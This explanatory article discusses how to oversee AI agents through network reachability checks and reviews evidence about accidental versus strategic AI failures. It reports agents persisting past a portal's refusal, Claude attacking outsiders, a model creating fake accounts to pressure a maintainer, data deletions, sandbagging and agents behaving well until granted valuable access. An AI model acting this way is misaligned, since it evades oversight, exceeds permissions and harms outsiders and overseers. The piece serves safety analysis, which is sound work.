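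Agents may also persist after a refusal. Pearce mentions a recent incident in which an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after the portal denied its first request.

A supervisor who can't list an agent's possible actions can often list the systems it can reach. If the agent's machine has no direct or indirect route to the payroll database, no program the agent runs there can change anybody's salary. This is true whether the agent is malicious, mistaken or following instructions that an attacker hid in a document.

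Network checkers are particularly well suited to this kind of question because they can calculate whether any packet could travel from an agent's sandbox to the internet. An engineer can then try to send one. The check should include any service that two sandboxes share, because one agent could leave data there for another.

Anthropic's four incidents show why companies need to test whether an agent can reach the internet rather than rely on what its instructions say. In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An automatic connection test at the start of each run could have caught the error before Claude did anything.

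The software that enforces limits from outside the agent may contain security flaws, and models are now very good at finding them. A limit that works whatever an agent's motives are may therefore still fail if the agent is capable enough. The company has to keep that software patched and give the agent only the access to it that the job requires.

An agent can also do harm through work it has permission to do. Permissions can keep an agent away from a database, but they can't ensure that it writes good code. Anthropic considers a threat it calls "diffuse sandbagging", in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability and the damage comes from many tasks together.

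### Accidental and strategic failures

Unlike an accidental failure, a strategic one depends on what the agent expects its supervisor to notice. The agent chooses when to misbehave, or what to hide, according to how closely it thinks someone is watching. The outages at AWS, Rogers, AT&T and Optus were accidental. The deletions at PocketOS and Replit probably were too, since nothing published about them suggests that either agent was waiting for a chance to do damage.

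Experience from managing networks applies most directly to accidental mistakes by AI agents. Suppose a storage agent misreads some dates and wrongly deletes one disk in 50. If the company checks every deletion in a trial on 150 disks, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

Suppose an agent works perfectly until it gains access to something valuable. A trial won't reveal the problem, whether it covers 150 disks or 10,000. The clean record may even persuade the company to grant the access the agent was waiting for. A limit on which disks the agent can delete would still work, because it doesn't depend on detecting the agent's plan.

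Real incidents can be hard to classify. A configuration error left AISI's exercises with no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also said it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. Both facts suggest an accident caused by a badly designed test.

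Other evidence suggests that Mythos 5 acted strategically. AISI saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", and the model had created fake accounts to pressure the software project's maintainer. When asked separately in the replays, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. If it had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, being told that the target was real should have lowered the attack rate. But it may not have believed the researchers, so the replays don't prove that it understood the harm and went ahead anyway.

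Companies have an incentive to describe such cases as accidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had attacked outsiders. Anthropic attributed the incidents to "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked back that explanation. A misconfiguration can explain how an agent reached a real system, but investigators still have to examine what it tried to do there.

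Showing that a model would never fail strategically is much harder. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

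They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version gave them a worse impression of its monitoring than the public evidence did.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not check the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

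The low estimate also goes out of date quickly, because an argument that an AI model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe has to be made again for each stronger model. A proof that no packet can leave a sandbox, by contrast, remains valid until somebody changes the network, provided that the checker's model of the network is accurate.
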